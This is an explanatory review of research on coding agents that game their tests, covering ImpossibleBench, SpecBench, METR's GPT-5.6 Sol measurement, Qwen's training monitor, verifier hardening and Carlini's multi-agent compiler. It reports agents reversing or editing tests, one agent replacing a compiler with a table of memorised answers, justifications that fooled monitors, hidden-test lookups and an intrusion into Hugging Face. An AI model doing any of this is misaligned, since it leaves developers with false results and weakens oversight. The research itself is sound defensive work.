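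Models that monitor for cheating miss more of it in larger projects. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read records of successful cheating, the models caught 86 to 89% of it on contest problems but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case the monitor missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to make Django prefer a new option name over an outdated one. It did so, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence. Opus 4.1 then reversed the order and justified the change as backward compatibility, which the monitor accepted.

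### Is it cheating to trust the tests?

A developer who gives an agent a vague paragraph and a precise test may well want the agent to trust the test over the paragraph. Gabor and colleagues raise this objection to both their own benchmark and *ImpossibleBench*. They note that many of the cheating attempts in *ImpossibleBench*, especially by models from companies other than OpenAI, consisted of correcting a wrong test. They say this would arguably be the right thing to do if the agent had not been explicitly told to leave the tests alone.

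Zhong and colleagues argue that an agent that passes the tests has disobeyed, because they told agents to put the specification first. The records in the conference version of *ImpossibleBench* support this argument, since several agents recognised the flaw and continued. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed a real bug in a machine-learning library, confirmed with a separate script that the test was wrong, reversed the test and said so in its summary. When o3 was given contradictory tests in Django, it cited the instruction to stop and then reasoned, "I can't just stop."

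This answers the objection about obedience, at least for the strict prompts. It doesn't answer it for the loosest prompt, which asked for something impossible, so GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% may mostly show that the model follows clear instructions on contest problems. The cheating rate also treats very different outcomes as the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left a correct program and openly reported that it had corrected the test, while GPT-5's workaround on the other Django task damaged the program. The rate with read-only tests is a better guide to that kind of damage, because a model can then pass only by changing the program.

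Some agents may also have misread the task. Zhong and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether Opus 4.1 invented its backward-compatibility argument or misunderstood what the issue required. Conflicting tests make such a mistake much less likely, since no reading of the specification satisfies both tests. If misreading explained most of the cheating, cheating rates should fall steeply on those tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 76% to 54%, but Opus 4.1's barely changed and o3's rose from 39% to 49%.

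Clearer instructions can remove some of the doubt. In one condition, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) adds a sentence saying that the specification takes priority, that the agent should leave the contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. The prompts in *ImpossibleBench* never said that leaving a test failing would be acceptable, and the harness treated doing so as a failure.

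### Results for 2026 models

Newer models still cheat on tasks that aren't designed to be impossible. *CheatBench* (2026) gives agents assignments that call for honest work but leave opportunities to cheat, and finds cheating common among current agents across ten categories, including coding.

Cheating has made some measurements unusable, as METR (2026) found in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. In some attempts, it obtained information about hidden tests or source code that revealed the expected answer.

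METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's.

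None of the three treatments shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which was often untrue in Cursor's comparison. METR calls none of its figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were being scored.

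Asking a model whether it cheated isn't reliable either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, which the institute thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding.

The most recent model releases may have reversed the trend. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for confirmed reward hacking in five groups of benchmark tasks, including SWE-Bench Pro. The rate generally rose from one model release to the next, then fell with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, most sharply on SWE-Bench Pro. The study did not equalise the agents' access to project histories and the internet, so differences in access could explain some of the change. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in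 visible misbehaviour might mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

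## SpecBench: visible and held-out tests for whole programs

The agents in *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie* solved contest problems or made small changes to existing projects. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write whole programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel (the core that controls the hardware and runs other programs). The researchers then compared the finished programs' results on tests the agents had worked with and on tests they had never seen.

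### Single features and combinations

The benchmark appeared in May 2026 and has 30 tasks. For each one, the agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and a visible test suite in which each test checks one feature. The held-out tests combine those features as ordinary use would. The specification warns the agent to expect combined use, and a reference solution passes both suites, so the tasks are possible. The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two results:

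gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 90% of the visible tests and 70% of the held-out ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. SpecBench's held-out tests, unlike those Gabor and colleagues used in *EvilGenie*, are of a different kind from the visible ones, so they can reveal faults that no visible test would trigger.

In one task, agents must build a database that runs queries written in SQL. A query for the departments with more than ten employees combines three operations. JOIN matches each employee with a department, GROUP BY groups the employees by department, and HAVING keeps only the groups with more than ten. Agents often wrote separate code for each operation, and each piece passed its own visible tests. In a combined query, however, the grouping code couldn't find the department column, because the JOIN code had added it and the two pieces shared no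 record of which columns existed. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones.

Zhao and colleagues call this "feature isolation" and describe it as the most common failure. Fixing it means redesigning the program around a shared record of tables and columns. An agent that already passes every visible test gets no signal that it should do this.

### Program size and model strength

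The study used three agent harnesses: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with models from several other companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. All the models came close to full marks on the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely.

The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues plotted each run's gap against the number of lines in the reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Programs of similar size can differ in how difficult their features' interactions are and how neatly they divide into parts.

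Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of interactions between parts, which grows much faster than the number of features. Their test counts suggest another cause. The last column below shows the average number of visible tests divided by the average size of the reference solution.

| Size of reference solution | Average lines | Average visible tests | Average held-out tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
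|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 1.2 |

The visible suites barely grew with the programs, so each visible test had to cover almost nine times as much code in the largest group as in the smallest. Part of the trend may come from having fewer tests for the amount of code. The increase might be smaller in a project that kept adding tests as its code grew, but SpecBench can't show this.

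Stronger models had smaller gaps. The study measured strength roughly, using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Visible scores hardly differed between models, so a team that switched to a cheaper model could see the same test results but get a worse program. Strong models could still have large gaps. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 points in the study's comparison of search methods.

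### A compiler replaced by a table of answers

In SpecBench, an outer program called the search loop decides which version of the code the agent works on next. One of the search methods is AIDE, a product of Weco AI, where all four SpecBench researchers work. *AIDE* (2025) describes a method that stores every version in a tree, uses an evaluator to give each one a single score, and chooses which to improve using a search policy. In SpecBench, the score was the visible pass rate. At each step, AIDE picked a promising version and had the agent write a new draft, fix a fault or make an improvement.

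In one AIDE run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the run, Codex used GCC, an established C compiler installed on the machine, to get the outputs of the visible test programs. It saved them in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a hash, a short code computed from each program's text. The new program hashed whatever C program it received, looked up the saved output and produced code that printed it. It had no code for analysing or translating C. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones.

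AIDE's search discarded the genuine compiler and selected the table the agent had written, because the table had the higher visible score. A person who saw only the two visible scores would probably have made the same choice. Work on a genuine compiler makes a few more tests pass at a time, while a table of answers passes almost all of them at once. So if the search keeps the program with the highest score, an agent that tries such a trick in only one step out of dozens will still deliver it.

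Simple precautions would have exposed this table. Adding a comment to a test program changes its hash but not its behaviour, so the lookup would fail. Removing GCC from the machine would have taken away the source of the answers, though an agent might still copy expected outputs from the test files. Held-out tests are a more general defence because they catch any program that works only on the visible inputs.

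However, the gap alone would have been a poor way to choose between compilers. The genuine one had a gap of 10 points, and a compiler that failed every test would have had a gap of zero. A much more complete compiler that Anthropic had built with Claude had a gap of 14.5 points on the same tests. Evaluators need both pass rates to tell a good program from one that is equally bad on both suites.

### Longer search

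Zhao and colleagues compared AIDE with two simpler methods. Linear search repeatedly revises a program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program in sequence but keeps the version with the best visible score. None of the three was reliably better than the others. With Codex, AIDE had the highest held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

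Giving agents more steps to revise their programs did not close the gap between visible and held-out test results. The code repository, WecoAI's *SpecBench*, offers preset runs of 5 to 50 steps, and the study measured the gap at each step. The average gap for the middle half of the runs stayed above zero throughout, and it rose in the later steps with Codex and Claude Code. The 90th-percentile gap often grew as well. Longer search improved some programs, but it also produced more versions that passed the visible tests for the wrong reasons.

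Zhao and colleagues also present an earlier Weco AI study in which agents had up to 100 steps to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran by itself, but not how fast a whole model trained with it. The share of tasks where measured kernel speed improved exceeded the share where training speed improved by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100. The study counts any gain in kernel speed without a gain in training speed as reward hacking. That is too broad, because a kernel can be genuinely faster and still make no difference if training spends little time on it.

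The same study tested having the model review its own history for signs of reward hacking. On the kernels, this lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60% in two of four settings and did not help in the other two. On a second set of tasks, one of the settings that had helped with kernels raised the rate from 44% to 65%.

Weco AI has a commercial interest in how these search methods compare, and three of the four SpecBench researchers also wrote the paper on AIDE. However, the results don't favour AIDE, and the most damaging example comes from one of its runs. The inconsistent figures are a greater concern. *SpecBench* gives a total of 2,046 runs, but the figures for the three harnesses add up to 1,912. It also states a cost of $38,904 and 2,739 hours of computing time, but the listed amounts add up to $33,458 and 2,556 hours. A group of runs missing from the breakdown could explain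 these three differences. The list of 30 tasks also has 31 entries. These discrepancies don't show that the scores are wrong, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on small differences between them.

### Adding combination tests

Zhao and colleagues tested whether it helps to let the agent see tests that combine features. They used three visible suites and left the held-out tests unchanged. The first suite had only the usual single-feature tests, the second added tests of several features together, and the third added combinations about as hard as the held-out ones.

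For the SQL database, adding combination tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it hardly changed.

The SQL result makes sense if the agent could build a shared record of columns and needed only a failing test to show that the program lacked one. However, the evidence is thin because the task has only 11 held-out tests. Each is worth about 9 points, so the whole improvement amounts to roughly three tests.

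Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added compiler tests imposed conflicting requirements on closely connected code. More memorisation could have had the same effect, since lookup tables produced gaps of up to 99 points on this task. The gap is also hard to interpret in this experiment because changing the visible suite can change both pass rates. If an agent fails the new visible tests, its visible score falls and the gap shrinks, even though the program is no better. The held-out score alone would measure improvement more clearly.

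The kind of test matters more here than the number of tests. One query that joins, groups and filters can expose a fault that ten more tests of JOIN alone can't. Such a test helps if the agent can fix the fault once it knows about it. If it can't, more tests add failures and may make a shortcut more attractive. Once the agent can see the combination tests, the developer needs new held-out tests to check whether the visible ones helped. Some companies keep held-out scenarios for their own products.

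### How much of the gap is reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and held-out test results as reward hacking, so a gap of zero means there was none. They argue that the specification already requires everything in the held-out tests, so an agent that passes only the visible ones has met the measure without delivering what the user asked for. They also inspected programs by hand and sorted them into genuine solutions, feature isolation, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits. They found that deliberate exploits were rare, and they say that feature isolation isn't deliberate. Under the Qwen Team's narrower definition, which requires active exploitation, most of these failures are ordinary false accepts.

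Difficulty alone can produce a gap between visible and held-out scores. Suppose an agent never tries to get around a test, and its code for each feature has a 95% chance of working in a new combination, independently of the other features. A held-out test that combines four features then has an 81% chance of passing (0.95⁴). If the agent has fixed every fault the visible tests reveal, it scores 100% on those and about 81% on held-out tests of this kind, a gap of 19 points.

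The reference solution shows that the held-out tests can be passed, but combining features may still be harder than implementing each one alone. Of the 299 held-out tests for the C compiler task, 61 check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, and Zhao and colleagues say that failures on these are not failures to combine features. A compiler should reject such programs, but failing to do so is different from gaming the 46 visible tests.

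Stronger models have smaller gaps, which also fits this explanation, since better programmers leave fewer faults. The smaller gaps don't rule out cheating, because the evidence on whether stronger models cheat less is mixed. In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally cheated more. Gabor and colleagues found that reward hacking generally fell as models solved more problems, but warned that it might only have moved to harder tasks.

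Counting exploits directly gives a different result from measuring the gap. For *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help examine the logs of 1,300 runs on 20 long programming tasks. They found an attempted exploit in 13.8% of the runs. In 10.2%, the submitted work contained a completed exploit, though the benchmark's defences caught all of these. The rate of completed exploits was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Of the 526 failures the researchers classified, 73% were programs that didn't work or runs that ran out of time, and 15% were reward hacking. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of logs can miss an agent that quietly fits its program to the visible tests. SpecBench's gap includes the effect of such overfitting, but can't separate it from the effect of honest mistakes.

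*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) calls the same kind of difference the deployment gap, a more neutral name. The benchmark, from the company Mercor, has 26 long engineering tasks, eight of them in software. Scores run from 0 for the starting version to 100 for an estimate of what is attainable. Across 14 recent models, scores averaged 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases available to the agents. Only 1.3% of 2,912 runs contained an exploit attempt, far too few to explain that difference. The gap averaged about 11 points where the designers drew both sets of cases in the same way and 24 where the hidden cases differed by design. SpecBench's held-out tests also differ by design, so even honest work is likely to show a sizeable gap.

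*OWE-Bench* found that visible scores are still useful for choosing between attempts, despite cases like the memorised compiler. Choosing the best of eight attempts by visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random choice, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. On software tasks, this method recovered only a third of the possible gain, and one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. On two tasks, agents given an extra hour and told to validate each change did no better than agents given a neutral instruction. Cole and colleagues conclude that the agents' checks resembled the cases they already had.

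Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap between visible and held-out scores, at 35 points, about twice the median of the other models. In a task to turn drawings into three-dimensional parts, its best attempt rebuilt two example parts exactly but got similar hidden parts badly wrong. Cole and colleagues don't know why some agents fit the visible tests so closely. They mention one possible explanation, which they have not tested, that training rewards models for passing the tests they can see.

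## Qwen's coding models: tests as the training reward

Alibaba's Qwen Team trains its coding models on tasks built much like those in SWE-bench and uses the tests to provide the reward. *The Verification Horizon*, which the team published in June 2026, describes how its models exploited those tests and how the team responded. This is a company's account of its own products, and many of the models in it are internal versions that outsiders can't examine.

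### From pull request to training task

The tasks come from an automated pipeline. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 33.3 million GitHub pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them down to about a million. They dropped very large changes and changes without recognisable tests, and prioritised those linked to an issue. A language model then separated each merged change into the fix and the test edits.

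Next, a building agent takes the project as it stood before the fix, adds the new tests, installs the project's dependencies and writes a script that runs the tests and reports only pass or fail. The agent can switch between the old and the fixed code to check that the script fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. If it doesn't, the agent sees what went wrong and tries again. On a separate set of pull requests, these retries raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

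The building agent also has a check to pass, and can do so without testing anything. A script that searches the source files for a line of the fix will fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, but never run the program. A language model therefore inspects each script and rejects those that only match text. On 320 sample pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the two versions apart in 85.0% of cases, and scripts that also passed this inspection in 77.8%. The figures for Qwen's own building model were 82.5% and 78.4%.

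If the developers' tests are hard to run separately, the building agent may write its own. The pipeline produced 807,693 tasks, about 350 times as many as SWE-bench has, from more than 52,000 projects.

### Tests that don't match the instruction

The fail-then-pass check compares two versions of a program and never uses the instruction that the model will receive. In one task from a genetics project, the whole instruction is "Code to delete a dataset", but the test requires the developer's exact output message, including a typo. The task is accepted because the old code can't delete datasets and fails the test, while the developer's fix has the same typo and passes. A solution that deletes the dataset but spells the message correctly would earn no reward.

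Other tasks have worse mismatches. One instruction consists of the words "do-while loop", but the tests also require an unrelated operator. Another refers to comments in a private Slack channel. A third describes a plasma-physics library that won't load when an optional package is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations.

To find such tasks, the Qwen Team built a judge agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It rates how clear the instruction is and classifies the tests as consistent with the instruction, stricter than it, or more lenient than it.

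The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. On clarity, every version of the judge had an F1 score above 90%. F1 combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the judge found). Judging whether the tests matched the instruction was harder. The best version, which also saw examples and the reference solution, had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 87.2%. If a positive verdict means that the tests match, as the labels suggest, about one in four of the tasks it approved had mismatched tests.

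Filtering with this judge improved later training, raising scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and leaving them about the same on SWE-bench Verified, though these benchmarks have faulty tests of their own. The team also found many more low-quality tasks among those its model never solved than among those it usually solved, so an unfair task can look like a hard one. An unfair task uses up computing time, and if every attempt scores zero, training has nothing to reinforce.

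### Penalising shortcuts during training

Tests check only the final code, so they can't distinguish a fix the model worked out from one it copied. The Qwen Team had already removed later history from the projects and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then looked for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour in attempts at the training tasks by Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's models.

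The most common behaviours were fitting the code to visible tests (30.0% of attempts) and searching the project's history (21.1%). Attempts with either behaviour passed less often than the 60.0% average, as did those that involved tampering with the tests or the test harness. Agents retrieved a finished fix in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed.

The team infers that removing known leaks had reduced the benefit of exploiting them. Another possible explanation is that a model tampers mainly on tasks it is already failing, which would by itself lower the pass rate. The categories are also broad. One example given of test tampering is an agent that added a separate file to the test folder to reproduce a bug, which is an ordinary step in debugging.

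The team responded with a behaviour monitor that records each training attempt's commands, network access, opened and edited files, and final patch, and compares them with a list of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for and the intervention that follows. An attempt that matches a high-risk pattern loses reward even if it passes the tests. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds recurring new shortcuts to the list.

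The table compares Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one that the monitor doesn't flag. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes (%) | Passes with a monitored shortcut (%) | All passes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
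| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

On average, clean passes rose by 20 points and passes with a shortcut almost disappeared. Total passes fell by nearly 8 points, so anyone comparing the two models by ordinary benchmark scores would have chosen the one trained without the monitor.

### A result measured by the monitor itself

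The same kind of monitor shaped the training and produced the figures for clean and shortcut passes. A model can reduce its flagged passes by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking ones the monitor doesn't detect, and the table would look the same either way. *The Verification Horizon* reports no independent measure that could distinguish the two. The benchmark tests are independent of the monitor, but a copied fix passes them too. The team could have had people read a sample of clean passes, or checked them with a second monitor that wasn't used in training.

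Another check could be to run Qwen-Turbo in Cursor's strict harness, which blocks most internet access and removes the project's history. If the 60.53% of clean passes are genuine, the model's score should barely change.

The starting figure of 40.22% is also doubtful, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure. Qwen-Turbo might have been able to solve some of those tasks without shortcuts, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could in Cursor's comparison. Part of its 20-point rise may therefore come from no longer using shortcuts on tasks it could already solve, which is an improvement but not a gain in programming ability. The fall in the listed shortcuts is more convincing because it is so large and appears on all three benchmarks.

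*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did have an independent measure, in a much simpler setting. Its models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each model received one file for the expression and another with the test, and could change both. The training reward came from the test and basic formatting. A separate calculation, not used in training, checked the expression against the original numbers and target. An attempt that passed the test but failed this calculation counted as reward hacking. Real software tasks rarely have such an easy and exact check, but a hidden test suite or a human review of a sample could partly serve the same purpose.

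### A judge that operates the page

Web pages need a different verifier because code can run without errors and still produce a page with a broken menu or unreadable text. The Qwen Team first used a static judge, a model that used a checklist to score the source code and static screenshots. It ranked eight coding models in much the same order as people did. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons, which matters because training uses individual scores.

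When the team used static judges as the reward, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The team then built an interactive judge, in which one model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out, and a second model scores the recording. With this reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

The team attributes the improvement to a reward based on the page's behaviour. That is plausible, but the interactive judge also receives the source code, so it could still respond to length. The team's own human evaluation provides some independent evidence. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 when the team used the judge to select the best of four attempts for further training.

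### Must verifiers change as models improve?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. A stronger model finds flaws in the verifier that a weaker one missed, and passing becomes a less reliable sign of success until someone repairs them.

The paper's experiments only partly support this. Without the monitor, clean passes fell sharply late in training, even though the ordinary pass rate could stay high. This shows that the tests needed a supplement, but not that the supplement needed updating, because the team never compared its evolving monitor with a fixed one. The web-page experiment could support the opposite view, since the team replaced a judge that models exploited with a better one and mentions no further changes during training.

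A further experiment used an agent to judge whole programs. The team measured how often it picked, from up to four programs, the one that did best on the original projects' tests. Revising the judge's instructions raised the figure from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%. The revisions corrected faults the judge had from the start, such as grading code without running it or repairing code before grading it, rather than responding to stronger programmers.

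The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which implies that no automatic verifier can judge every program's behaviour without any false accepts or false rejects. However, the theorem applies equally to programs by weak and strong models. It also allows a verifier that never accepts wrong work but sometimes rejects correct work, such as a proof checker with a correct specification.

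An audit from outside Qwen, first published in June 2026 and revised in November, provides better evidence. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan gave the models the issue, the tests and part of the reference solution, then ran the passing patches alongside the reference solution. A task counted as hackable if a patch behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input.

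Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% on average, with the same tests. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, but the rate still rises from 8.2% to 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes. Rajan had told both models to cheat, whereas a model in training first has to discover that cheating increases its reward. The comparison supports rechecking verifiers with each stronger model, but it doesn't show that every verifier will eventually fail.

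### Repairing verifiers automatically

Rebuilding tests for hundreds of thousands of tasks would require automation, and models also make mistakes when they repair tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the bad patches for 11 tasks that had appeared hackable, then ran the new tests on each task's reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed, so they would have penalised correct work in training. A closer look at six of the failing tests found errors such as a wrong import path and a check that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

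Developers can discard such tests by running each one on the reference solution. But the bad patch may also pass a test that the reference solution passes, in which case the test blocks nothing. Rajan had a language model judge whether each test blocked its target, then checked the verdicts by running the tests. Of the 61 claims of success that could be checked, 30 were wrong. Among tests that had first gone through the reference-solution filter, 16 of 42 such claims were wrong. In the run without the filter, the judge labeled 7 of the 8 truly hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

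These samples are small, and Sonnet 4 is an old model. An error in Rajan's software also aimed the tests in some runs at the wrong patches. Still, the results changed the audit. Its first version had relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired. It had also mistakenly counted three tasks as hackable when the supposedly bad patches were correct fixes. In later work on training data, Rajan counted a repair only if its test passed on the reference solution and failed on the incorrect patch, and obtained such tests for 290 of 324 incorrect patches.

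In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues repeat the attack after each repair, because testing a repair against one bad patch doesn't show what the next attack will find. They first move the verifier into a separate environment and copy over only the files it needs to grade, so an agent can't alter the verifier directly. One model then reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to pass without doing the task. Another model repairs the weakness, and the first model tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

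The loop accepts a repair only after three checks. A reviewing model looks for changes to what the task requires, all stored legitimate solutions must still pass, and a new agent must solve the task honestly without seeing the verifier. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but the new agent's honest solution failed because the repaired setup no longer copied a file it needed. The repairing model restored the file and kept the protection against the attack.

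Zeng and colleagues made the repairs with a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and tested them with stronger models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. All figures are percentages of attempts. The attack columns cover attempts in which the researchers told the model to cheat.

| State of the verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks without its code | Successful attacks with its code |
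|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate environment only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| After 15 rounds of repair | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| One repair after up to 15 attacks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| 15 rounds without the three checks | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

Separating the verifier stopped many attacks with little harm to honest work. Repeated repair stopped more attacks than a single repair based on a batch of attacks. Without the three checks, the verifier became slightly harder to attack, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%. A low attack rate is a poor goal on its own, since a verifier that rejects everything would have a rate of zero.

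The hardened verifiers are still far from secure. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, at least one of its three attacks succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks. This weakness matters for reinforcement learning because a model may attempt each task many times, but a model in training normally can't read the verifier's code and isn't told to cheat. The method's recorded cost was about $1.45 per task, excluding some model calls, which makes it affordable for large collections. Zeng and colleagues leave the method's effect on training to future work.

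Human repairs also miss some flaws. Rajan tested 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the version that engineers had spent 404 hours repairing, and found successful hacks for 23.

### What else rewarded hacking teaches

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on successful attempts from a stronger model. If they select those attempts by whether the tests passed, the training data includes any hacks that passed.

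In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic task, only two of eight small models learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on 15,599 passing attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After these models went through reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked more than 96% of the problems in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. Correct answers, as measured by the independent calculation, declined as the test score rose. The researchers report that the behaviour carried over to ordinary programming problems.

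Public training data contains similar material. Rajan examined 873 passing attempts that other researchers had used to fine-tune an open coding model. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and with two other model reviews included, the estimates ranged from 6.4 to 10.5%. No person checked the labels. Some of these fixes deliberately special-cased the tests, but others may have been honest mistakes, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 1.2% in the arithmetic experiment.

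Rajan cites Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) among studies showing that models which learn reward hacking in real coding environments can go on to behave badly in other ways. Zeng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic post as evidence that training environments open to reward hacking contribute disproportionately to such misalignment. They also mention a study in which fine-tuning on harmless examples of reward hacking led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

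These findings may not apply equally to every false accept. A model that earns reward by disabling a test could learn something different from one that earns it with an honest but incomplete fix. Rajan cites a preregistered training experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed scores on held-out tests by only 0.20 points. But scores on programming problems wouldn't measure changes in how the model behaves elsewhere.

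## Claude's C compiler: a test harness written for the model

Most developers who use a coding agent can't retrain the model as the Qwen Team does, but they can change the tests, what the tests print, and the rules for sharing changes. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on *ImpossibleBench*, described two weeks of such work in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. This is a company's account of its own model, though outsiders have since tested the result.

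A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working at once, to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in usage fees, they had produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build Linux 6.9 for three families of processors. Nobody approved the agents' changes one by one. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

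### A loop without an end

Coding agents usually stop when they finish a task or have a question. Carlini's harness was a script of a few lines that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Every session received the same prompt, with instructions to divide the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work, choose what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. No test result could end the loop, though one agent ended it by accident when it ran a command that shut down every running script, including the loop itself.

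In the loops described so far, the agent finishes when the tests pass. Here the agent moved on to another problem after passing a test instead of stopping, and the failing tests served as its to-do list.

Each agent worked in its own container with a private copy of the code and shared its changes through git. To claim a task, an agent added a lock file, with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted the first claim and made the second agent pull that change before pushing its own. The second agent then found the lock file and chose another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed its own work and removed the lock file. Merge conflicts were common, but the agents could usually resolve them.

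No agent coordinated the others, and most took the next obvious problem, but Carlini gave some of them standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, which language models tend to produce. Others worked on documentation, the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced, and the design from the perspective of an experienced Rust developer. A test that checks a program's output gives an agent no reason to do most of this work.

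### Collected tests and a late gate

Carlini writes that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. Unlike most projects, his could draw on decades of tests written by compiler developers. He collected existing suites, including the GCC torture tests, a set of small C programs that are hard to compile correctly. He also wrote scripts that built open-source programs and checked the results. When he saw Claude repeat a mistake, he designed a test for it.

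When hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the suite, each agent moved on to a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua.

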